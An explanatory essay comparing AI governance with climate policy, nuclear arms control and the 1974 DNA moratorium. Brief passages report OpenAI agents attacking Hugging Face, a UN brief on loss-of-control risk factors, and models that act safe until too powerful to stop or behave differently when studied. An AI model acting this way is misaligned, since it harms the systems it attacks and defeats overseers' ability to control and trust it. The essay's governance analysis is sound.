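In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, however, cautiously supported the amended Californian bill, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs AI safeguards.

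The companies' most useful argument against regulation has been competition with China. The campaigner suspects that talk of an arms race is convenient for American companies that want to avoid strict rules at home. Like manufactured doubt, the argument is hard for a legislator to disprove. The competition is real, but companies can still exploit it to resist regulation.

Doubts about existential risk from AI also come from different sources than most climate denial. Independent scientists with no commercial stake in AI raise many of them. Researchers have not settled whether AI poses such a risk, so calling these scientists the new climate deniers would presume that they are wrong.

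### The IPCC and its counterparts in AI

The expert panel is the clearest example of what AI policy has borrowed from climate policy. Two bodies now play a role for AI similar to the IPCC's role for the climate. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government appointed Bengio to lead it. About thirty countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

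The UN's newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year under the General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), and it can add thematic briefs. Governments discuss its findings at a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, much as they discuss the IPCC's at climate summits. The Secretary-General put forward 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected, saying it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies", Inquirer reported.

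| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate authors, and a bureau that governments elect makes the selection | The chair recruits writers, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve each summary line by line | The writers | The panel |
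| How often it reports | Every six to seven years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs in between |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which slows the work but makes the summaries harder for them to dismiss afterwards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for the developing countries, argues that scientists lose credibility when governments interfere too much and lose influence when governments have no part in the work. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say over the UN's AI panel, but rich countries refused. Oweke also notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, although nearly everyone had agreed that it should be independent of them.

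A recent dispute in the IPCC shows how governments can use such a role. Since 2024 they have repeatedly failed to agree on when its next three reports should appear. Many want all three in time for a formal review of global climate progress in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). There is a case for delay, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes a timetable of under three years as unprecedented. But a delay would mean that governments set their next targets without the latest assessment.

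The sixth attempt failed in October 2026 and also left the IPCC short of money. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off discussing dates until March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that the reports could be ready for the review only if governments decided by the end of 2026.

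The IPCC's cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow for AI. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold in six years. The IPCC can work slowly because its main findings stay true for a long time. The Charney report's figure for warming is still about right, while a description of the best AI models from 2020 would be almost useless today.

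Annual reports are better but still too slow on their own, so the briefs matter. The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

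The drawback of publishing quickly is that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and no government has to accept them. Some questions about AI, such as who should pay when an agent does damage or how much a safety test can prove, change slowly enough for a longer study. The briefs could report what the newest systems do, and the annual reports could cover questions that will still be open a year later.

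### Advice from people who worked on climate

Climate specialists mostly agree that AI policy has less time to learn from its mistakes than climate policy had. Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, thinks governments had decades to take precautions on climate change but may have only years with AI. She wants powerful models to be licensed before companies deploy them. Schwab also compares AI to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, because in both cases a few actors could impose a global change before any rules exist.

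An article in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids". It borrows Martin Weitzman's argument about catastrophic risks, but most of its advice is about keeping public support. It recommends wage insurance and training for people who lose their jobs, and a permanent fund that invests part of AI's profits for the public, as Norway and Alaska do with oil money. The reasoning is that workers will vote against a transition they expect to lose from. The article also acknowledges that many sensible climate policies, including carbon prices, are still "gathering dust" in the United States, so the problem may not be a lack of good advice.

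*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, concentrates on mistakes the climate movement made. For years many campaigners treated adaptation, such as building flood defences, as a form of surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and changed his mind only much later. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to neglect defences against hacking or engineered diseases because they do not stop anyone from building dangerous systems.

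In the campaigner's view, activists also relied too heavily on graphs and fear, and not enough on things people noticed in their own lives. The article cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people worried about job losses and 27 per cent about rogue AI. The campaigner also thinks activists expected too much of disasters. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not change policy in proportion to the problem. Following the writer Roman Krznaric, the campaigner argues that a crisis leads to rapid change only when there is also a movement to exploit it and ideas ready to use. In the summer of 2026, AI policy had a crisis and plenty of ideas, but no large movement.

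One lesson from climate campaigning, that focusing on a threshold can mislead people, may not apply to AI. The climate movement set a limit of 1.5°C, and many people came to believe that disaster would begin there, although the harm grows with every fraction of a degree. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. One campaigner suspects that arguments about exactly when human-level AI will arrive are a similar distraction. This seems right for jobs, fraud and misinformation, but a system that people can no longer switch off would be a real threshold. An earlier essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), makes that exception and adds that governments cannot set a target a safe distance from the threshold because nobody knows where it is.

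The climate has thresholds too, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but most of these changes would take decades or centuries. Under the Paris Agreement, countries start with weak pledges and strengthen them every five years, on the assumption that a late start makes the damage worse but not total. This approach is therefore less useful to someone who expects AI to fail suddenly.

Climate policy also depends on measuring emissions. A government can add up the coal, oil and gas that its country burns, compare the result with its promise and work out how much of the remaining 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide it is using. AI risk has no comparable unit, so there is no total that changes when a model is made safer. People working on AI safety therefore cannot easily show their successes in the way that climate campaigners can with a photograph of a wind farm.

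### Cheap clean technology

Emissions have not followed the worst forecasts, mainly because alternatives to fossil fuels became cheap. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in 2023, according to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Governments paid for much of the early research and then subsidised buyers, most famously in Germany. Factories learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and each doubling of cumulative production has cut the price by roughly a fifth. Chinese manufacturers now make over 80 per cent of the world's panels.

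Cheap panels also weaken the incentive to free-ride. If the cost of a cut in the ten-country example fell from 3 to 0.5, a country would gain 0.5 by cutting even if nobody else did. This helps explain why China, which helped block a binding deal in Copenhagen in 2009, now accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid worldwide. China was also selling the panels, so it did not have to become more generous to make this change. The campaigner concludes that it is a mistake to assume that a rival will always be an obstacle.

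Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles have greatly slowed the growth of emissions but have not yet stopped it. They now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Total emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before. The dip in fossil emissions projected for 2026 is weaker evidence of a turning point, because it comes largely from an oil shock after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The projection's uncertainty range also includes a small rise.

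Some people hope safety research will make AI easier to regulate, as solar panels did for energy. The 2023 essay argues that technical advances make laws possible. Hardly anyone would have accepted a ban on petrol cars in 1975, and a government cannot require companies to label AI-generated pictures until someone invents a label that is hard to remove. If researchers found a cheap way to make powerful models reliably obedient, governments could require it without asking anyone to give up the technology.

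Part of this is already happening. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that buyers can see, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers may end up in court. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a model that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, because until then a customer couldn't tell it from a safe one. Solar power is now often cheaper than coal, but according to the essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI. Governments would probably have to keep paying for the research, or require companies to use it.

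Safety research would also have to move much faster than solar technology did. Solar panels took about half a century to become as cheap as they are now, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is worried about the next ten years.

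## Nuclear weapons: inspection, treaties and rivalry

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to consider whether testing one might kill everybody. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. This fusion would release more heat and might spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller took the idea to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, and to other colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

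### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

They concluded that it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The fullest record of their reasoning is a paper that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a year later, so their arguments before the test may have been less complete.

Burning air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when hot electrons radiate. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, so the physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The physicists therefore assumed the worst, that nuclei reacted every time they met and that all the energy stayed where it was released.

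Even on these assumptions, the losses were always greater. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6, as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* That minimum came at more than 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to consume about a thousand tonnes of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. The bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms. With a bomb that big, another effect would drain energy from the electrons and stop the reaction, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

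The 1946 paper gives a safety margin and no probability, though retellings often put the odds of disaster at three in a million. It ends with a call for more work because the argument was complicated and the experiments behind it were poor. In 1979 physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled the danger out more firmly. They found that the oceans would burn only if the water held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb went off.

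A margin of 1.6 would have given little reassurance if the physicists had missed something, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb missed a reaction involving lithium eight years later.

Nobody has a calculation like this for AI. The ignition problem had one mechanism, which obeyed known laws, and a natural worst case, since nuclei cannot react more often than they meet. Researchers know of no such law for losing control of AI. They also cannot test the risk by assuming the worst case, in which a future system outwits everybody who tries to stop it, because that assumes the disaster will happen. A model may also behave differently when it is being studied, whereas air does not. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) similarly think that accidents are easier to prevent with bombs and power stations because these are not intelligent systems that adapt.

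### The Baruch Plan

Physicists could rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they could not rule out nuclear war. In March 1946 a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed a way to prevent such a war. Its scientific advisers, among them Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors alone could stop a country from turning a peaceful nuclear plant into a bomb factory. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

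President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch made it tougher. Under his version, announced on 14 June 1946, countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The authority would begin by surveying uranium supplies, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would hand over its bombs last.

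The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with almost the opposite plan. The table compares the two plans with a second Soviet proposal and the treaty that governments eventually signed.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet proposal, 1946 | Soviet proposal, 1947 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | United States gives them up last | Destroyed within three months | Banned, as in 1946 | Five countries keep theirs and promise to negotiate |
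| Plants that could make bomb material | International authority runs them | Countries keep them | Countries keep them | Countries keep them |
| Checks | Authority's own staff, with wide rights to search | Each country polices itself | International inspectors visit periodically | International inspectors visit countries without bombs |
| Punishment | No veto | National law, and the veto stays | Security Council, with veto | Security Council, with veto |

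The Soviet Union had practical reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Goldschmidt explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that it relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from an American atomic attack. Inspectors would have found those locations, and the United States could then have abandoned the plan halfway through, while it still had its bombs. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to make a deal.

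American officials insisted on that order partly because they were sending soldiers home from Europe and counted on the bomb to deter a much larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between transparency and security, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other to attack.

On 30 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan had no chance of being adopted.

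Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes, so more competent diplomacy would not have saved it. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. Soviet documents support their view. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Stalin approved a Soviet call for international inspection in November 1946, after an adviser warned that the country seemed to oppose any checks. But in August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

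In June 1947 Gromyko proposed international inspectors with access to mines and nuclear plants. Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the talks, considered this very close to the treaty of 1968. The United States had so few bombs in those years that it could not have hidden many. Goldschmidt believed that a universal treaty along the lines of Gromyko's proposal could have greatly slowed the arms race, or even prevented it.

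Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger case about 1946. Goldschmidt's view is harder to dismiss because nobody tested the 1947 offer, but periodic visits to declared plants would probably not have found Stalin's secret ones. Zaidi and Dafoe thought equality between the two powers was one of the changes that might have made a deal possible, and it arrived by the late 1960s. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty became possible only then, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

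If they are right, a plan for AI that preserves an American lead will look to China much as Baruch's plan looked to Stalin. But the leading Chinese developers seem to be months behind the Americans, whereas the Soviet Union in 1946 was three years from its first bomb. Because the gap is smaller, it should be easier to balance a deal between the two sides.

People who want an AI treaty have drawn different lessons from the failure to centralize control of nuclear weapons. A blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that a world monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than enforcement aimed at particular parts of it. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty and wants agreements that make it easier for them to do so. The blog post's lesson fits the history better, since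 the agreements that governments did reach left nuclear plants under national control.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament in good faith.

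Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, check the promise not to build bombs. Much of their work resembles an audit. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 500 kg and shipped 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If the inspectors measure 118 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. That gap might be a measurement error, and it is smaller than the 8 kg of plutonium that the agency treats as roughly enough to make a bomb. For uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the agency's figure is 25 kg.

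Measurement errors become dangerous in a very large plant. A factory that extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, could lose track of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and surprise visits. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, because a few stray particles can show what a plant has been enriching.

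An audit covers only the plants a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member in apparently good standing, had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it at sites they had regularly visited. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

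In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The treaty is only one reason so few countries have the bomb. American protection persuaded countries such as West Germany and Japan that they didn't need one, and many others could not have afforded it. But inspections made it easier for neighbouring countries to agree not to build nuclear weapons.

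India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Many countries also think that the five have broken their side of the bargain. Every five years or so, the members meet to review the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the May 2026 meeting ended in deadlock over Iran, after regional disputes had also prevented agreement at the 2015 and 2022 meetings. The treaty remains in force even without an agreed statement, but three failures in a row suggest that governments no longer agree on what they owe each other.

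### Arms control in 2026

The United States and Russia have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. The last one, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each a set number of inspections a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

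When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated a sentence from 1985, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limiting arsenals in their statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that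 they had set no timetable. In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

New START shows that verification is not the only obstacle to arms control. Inspectors made more than 300 visits under the treaty, and the two sides knew a great deal about each other's missiles. It still lapsed, after Russia invaded Ukraine and relations collapsed.

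### Counting chips instead of plutonium

An AI treaty would also need something for inspectors to count. In most proposals this is compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. Sastry and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, favour compute because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, unlike data and algorithms.

A limit on computing can be converted into a number of chips, roughly as the IAEA converts a bomb into kilograms of nuclear material. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. One chip would need about eighty years to reach the limit, and a thousand chips would need about a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore gaming computers and look for large groups of chips.

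Proposals for checking such a limit fall into several layers:

- Manufacturers would register each advanced chip and report every sale, so that inspectors know how many exist and who should have them.
- Satellites and electricity records would help to find undeclared data centres, since the largest use as much power as a city.
- Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and seal the connections between them to stop anyone from combining them into a bigger system.
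- Developers would keep records and save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training, chosen at random, and see whether they got the same result.

Random checks can expose cheating even when inspectors repeat only a small share of a developer's work. If a developer divides its records into 1,000 stretches and falsifies 50 of them to hide a forbidden run, inspectors who repeat 50 stretches chosen at random have a better than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. But they can repeat only what the developer has declared, so they would miss chips in a secret building, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret plants.

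Some specialists are fairly hopeful about verifying agreements on AI. According to Hatz, Baker studied how inspectors verified nuclear agreements and concluded that the difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level that arms controllers have handled before. Negotiators would have to focus on hardware, and engineers would have to start developing verification methods before a treaty requires them.

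The comparison with fissile material has serious weaknesses, however. Stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. An inspectorate could know the location of every chip in the world and still not know who has the model. This matters less for a model that needs thousands of chips to run, but many useful ones need only a few.

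A count of chips also goes out of date as methods improve. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 12 in four years. Bomb designers learned to use less plutonium too, but physics sets a minimum for starting a chain reaction, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

Inspectors can usually tell peaceful nuclear material from military material by measuring it, since most power stations use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. The chips that train a dangerous model, however, are the same as those that translate letters or screen medical scans. Hatz cites Hickey, who studied the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and thinks that AI agreements will depend on making permitted and forbidden systems easier to distinguish. Otherwise, inspectors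 would have to look at what the chips are doing, which would expose commercial and military secrets. The same trade-off defeated the Baruch Plan. Smuggled chips are also harder to detect than smuggled plutonium because they give off no radiation.

Finally, private companies build the leading AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe count this as one reason the nuclear case is a poor guide, because companies will press ahead whatever governments do. This is only partly persuasive, since a company, unlike Stalin's bomb programme, has offices, bank accounts and a government that can prosecute it. It is harder to deal with a government that wants its companies to win.

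### Deterrence and the race to build first

Nuclear deterrence works because both sides fear nuclear war. Once each can strike back after a surprise attack, the side that launches first is destroyed too, and more warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. An AI catastrophe might also come from building a system, before anyone decides to use it as a weapon.

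A simple example shows why this makes restraint harder. Suppose two rival governments could each build superintelligence. If only one builds it, that government gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both build it, each has an even chance of coming out ahead. Whoever builds it, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each government loses 1,000.

| What one government can expect | Catastrophe has a 5% chance | Catastrophe has a 20% chance |
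|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only it builds | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Only its rival builds | −100 − 50 = −150 | −100 − 200 = −300 |
| Both build | 0 − 50 = −50 | 0 − 200 = −200 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a government does better by building whether or not its rival does, though both would be better off if neither built. At 20 per cent, it no longer wants to build alone, but it will still build if it expects its rival to, because it would face the same catastrophe either way. Greater fear therefore makes an agreement attractive to keep if each side can see that the other is keeping it, but fear alone is not enough to stop a race.

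The numbers in this example are invented, and the change comes at 10 per cent. Real governments would disagree about both the risk and the prize. A government that believed a reassuring forecast would react differently to the same treaty than one that believed an alarming forecast. Nobody needed a forecast for nuclear weapons, because both sides knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city.

Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. In their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as Hatz describes it, a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres before it succeeded, and this expectation is meant to keep every country from trying.

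Sabotaging a rival's AI project resembles the preventive attack that some Americans wanted in the 1940s more than it resembles nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a bid for superintelligence might look like ordinary commercial research until late in the process. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how several generals argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, as did Bertrand Russell, who later wrote a manifesto against nuclear war. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. Its analysts also badly underestimated Soviet progress, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them. A government relying on sabotage would have to judge a rival's AI progress much more accurately, and a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

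Hatz also reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety research can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In this model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Such rivals may find a treaty easier to balance, but they may also have more reason to hurry if they don't get one.

### What researchers use the comparison for

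Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, studied what scholars learn from comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, and followed up the references. The 43 works she included were all mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without studying a nuclear example or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

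She sorted them into four groups by the problem they addressed: the early development of a powerful technology, security and strategy, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Several early works covered the 1940s, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and tried to prevent or control it. Recent ones more often cover later institutions, such as the NPT, or the safety rules for nuclear power.

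Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use ideas such as deterrence and stability to describe precisely how AI competition is different. The comparison also shows what to avoid. In his study of the Manhattan Project, for example, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated its secrecy. He concluded that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI, since rivals would steal the key ideas and leave them little time. The history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing their most powerful weapon to the UN.

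This is a good reply to critics who think the differences between chips and uranium settle the matter. It is less convincing on the third use. The Baruch Plan shows that officials can take a radical idea seriously, but it failed, and an idea that people can discuss may still be a bad one. Hatz's selection criteria also limit what she can show, because authors who had found nothing to learn from nuclear history would have had little reason to write a paper that met them. We therefore cannot use the 43 works to estimate how often the comparison misleads people. She does cite such critics, several of whom wrote in magazines, when discussing objections.

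### An international agency for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Supporters of such an agency hope it would set safety standards, inspect the largest projects, do its own research and help poorer countries benefit. Many see the IAEA as proof that rival governments will let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

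Critics reply that the comparison is misleading, and Hatz lists their main objections. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, and software is much harder to monitor than uranium. AI changes faster than international bodies can respond. Governments also disagree about the danger, whereas nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima. Hatz reports that many researchers advise against copying any single institution. Some expect or recommend a patchwork of bodies that borrow from the IAEA, the climate panel, aviation regulators and others.

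Enforcement is a weakness of the IAEA model, but the limits on whom it inspects may be a bigger one. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because the most dangerous systems would be there, and both could veto any punishment in the Security Council. New START is a better precedent for inspecting rival powers. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's weapons without giving an outside body power over either country. But the arrangement did not survive the breakdown in relations between them.

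The IAEA's history also counts against starting with an agency. It existed for more than a decade before the NPT gave it the job of checking all the nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency founded before any treaty might spend years on standards and research. That could still be worth doing, because inspectors would have tested their methods by the time governments wanted inspections.

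Many countries first joined the IAEA to share in the benefits of nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, would make a similar offer for AI. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. Such offers can be risky, as India showed in 1974 when it tested a nuclear device made with the help of a donated reactor. Sharing remote access to a model would be safer than sharing chips, because the supplier could cut off the access. It would also leave the recipients dependent on the supplier, and countries without nuclear weapons have complained about that kind of inequality since 1968.

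## Biotechnology and nuclear power: pauses, false alarms and the cost of caution

Diplomats took more than twenty years to get from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments after one published letter, and they started again the next year under rules they later relaxed. Caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops has lasted much longer. Critics of precaution expect restrictions on AI to last too, so it matters why only some of the earlier restrictions were relaxed.

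### The moratorium of 1974

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli* bacteria. Her plan began to worry other scientists in the summer of 1971, according to Yi (2025). *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have carried cancer-causing genes from person to person. Berg's group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in 1972, but Berg decided not to put the combined DNA into living bacteria.

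In a 1973 talk, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could soon do what Berg had decided against. Scientists in the audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and it formed a committee under Berg. In a letter in July 1974, the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on three types of experiment. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that all researchers kept to it, although some disagreed with it. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter and soon changed his mind.

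About 150 scientists and physicians met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could continue. Only four participants came from outside science. Their job, one of them recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if an organism escaped and hurt people. Quartz reported that Paul Berg, one of the organisers, noticed that participants saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own.

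The meeting ended the moratorium and set out four levels of precaution, matched to the estimated danger, plus a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. Physical containment ran from ordinary good practice at an open bench to sealed laboratories with airlocks. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. Anyone who broke the rules could lose federal funding. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines, but they did so anyway.

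### How the rules loosened

In 1979 two government scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, reported a direct test of the original fear. In a maximum-containment laboratory, their team put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Biologists were also learning that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had thought. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

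The guidelines were conditions for funding rather than a law, which helped because the NIH could change them without waiting for Congress. The scientists whose work the rules restricted also understood the evidence and had a strong reason to present it. They had expected from the start to relax the precautions as they learned more.

The feared hazards turned out to be close to non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether the people at Asilomar should have known that. The false alarm delayed three types of experiment by about seven months and inconvenienced researchers for some years. It also made laboratories safer. Newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced colleagues, and the guidelines forced them to learn better habits.

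Grace is less sure that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. She imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

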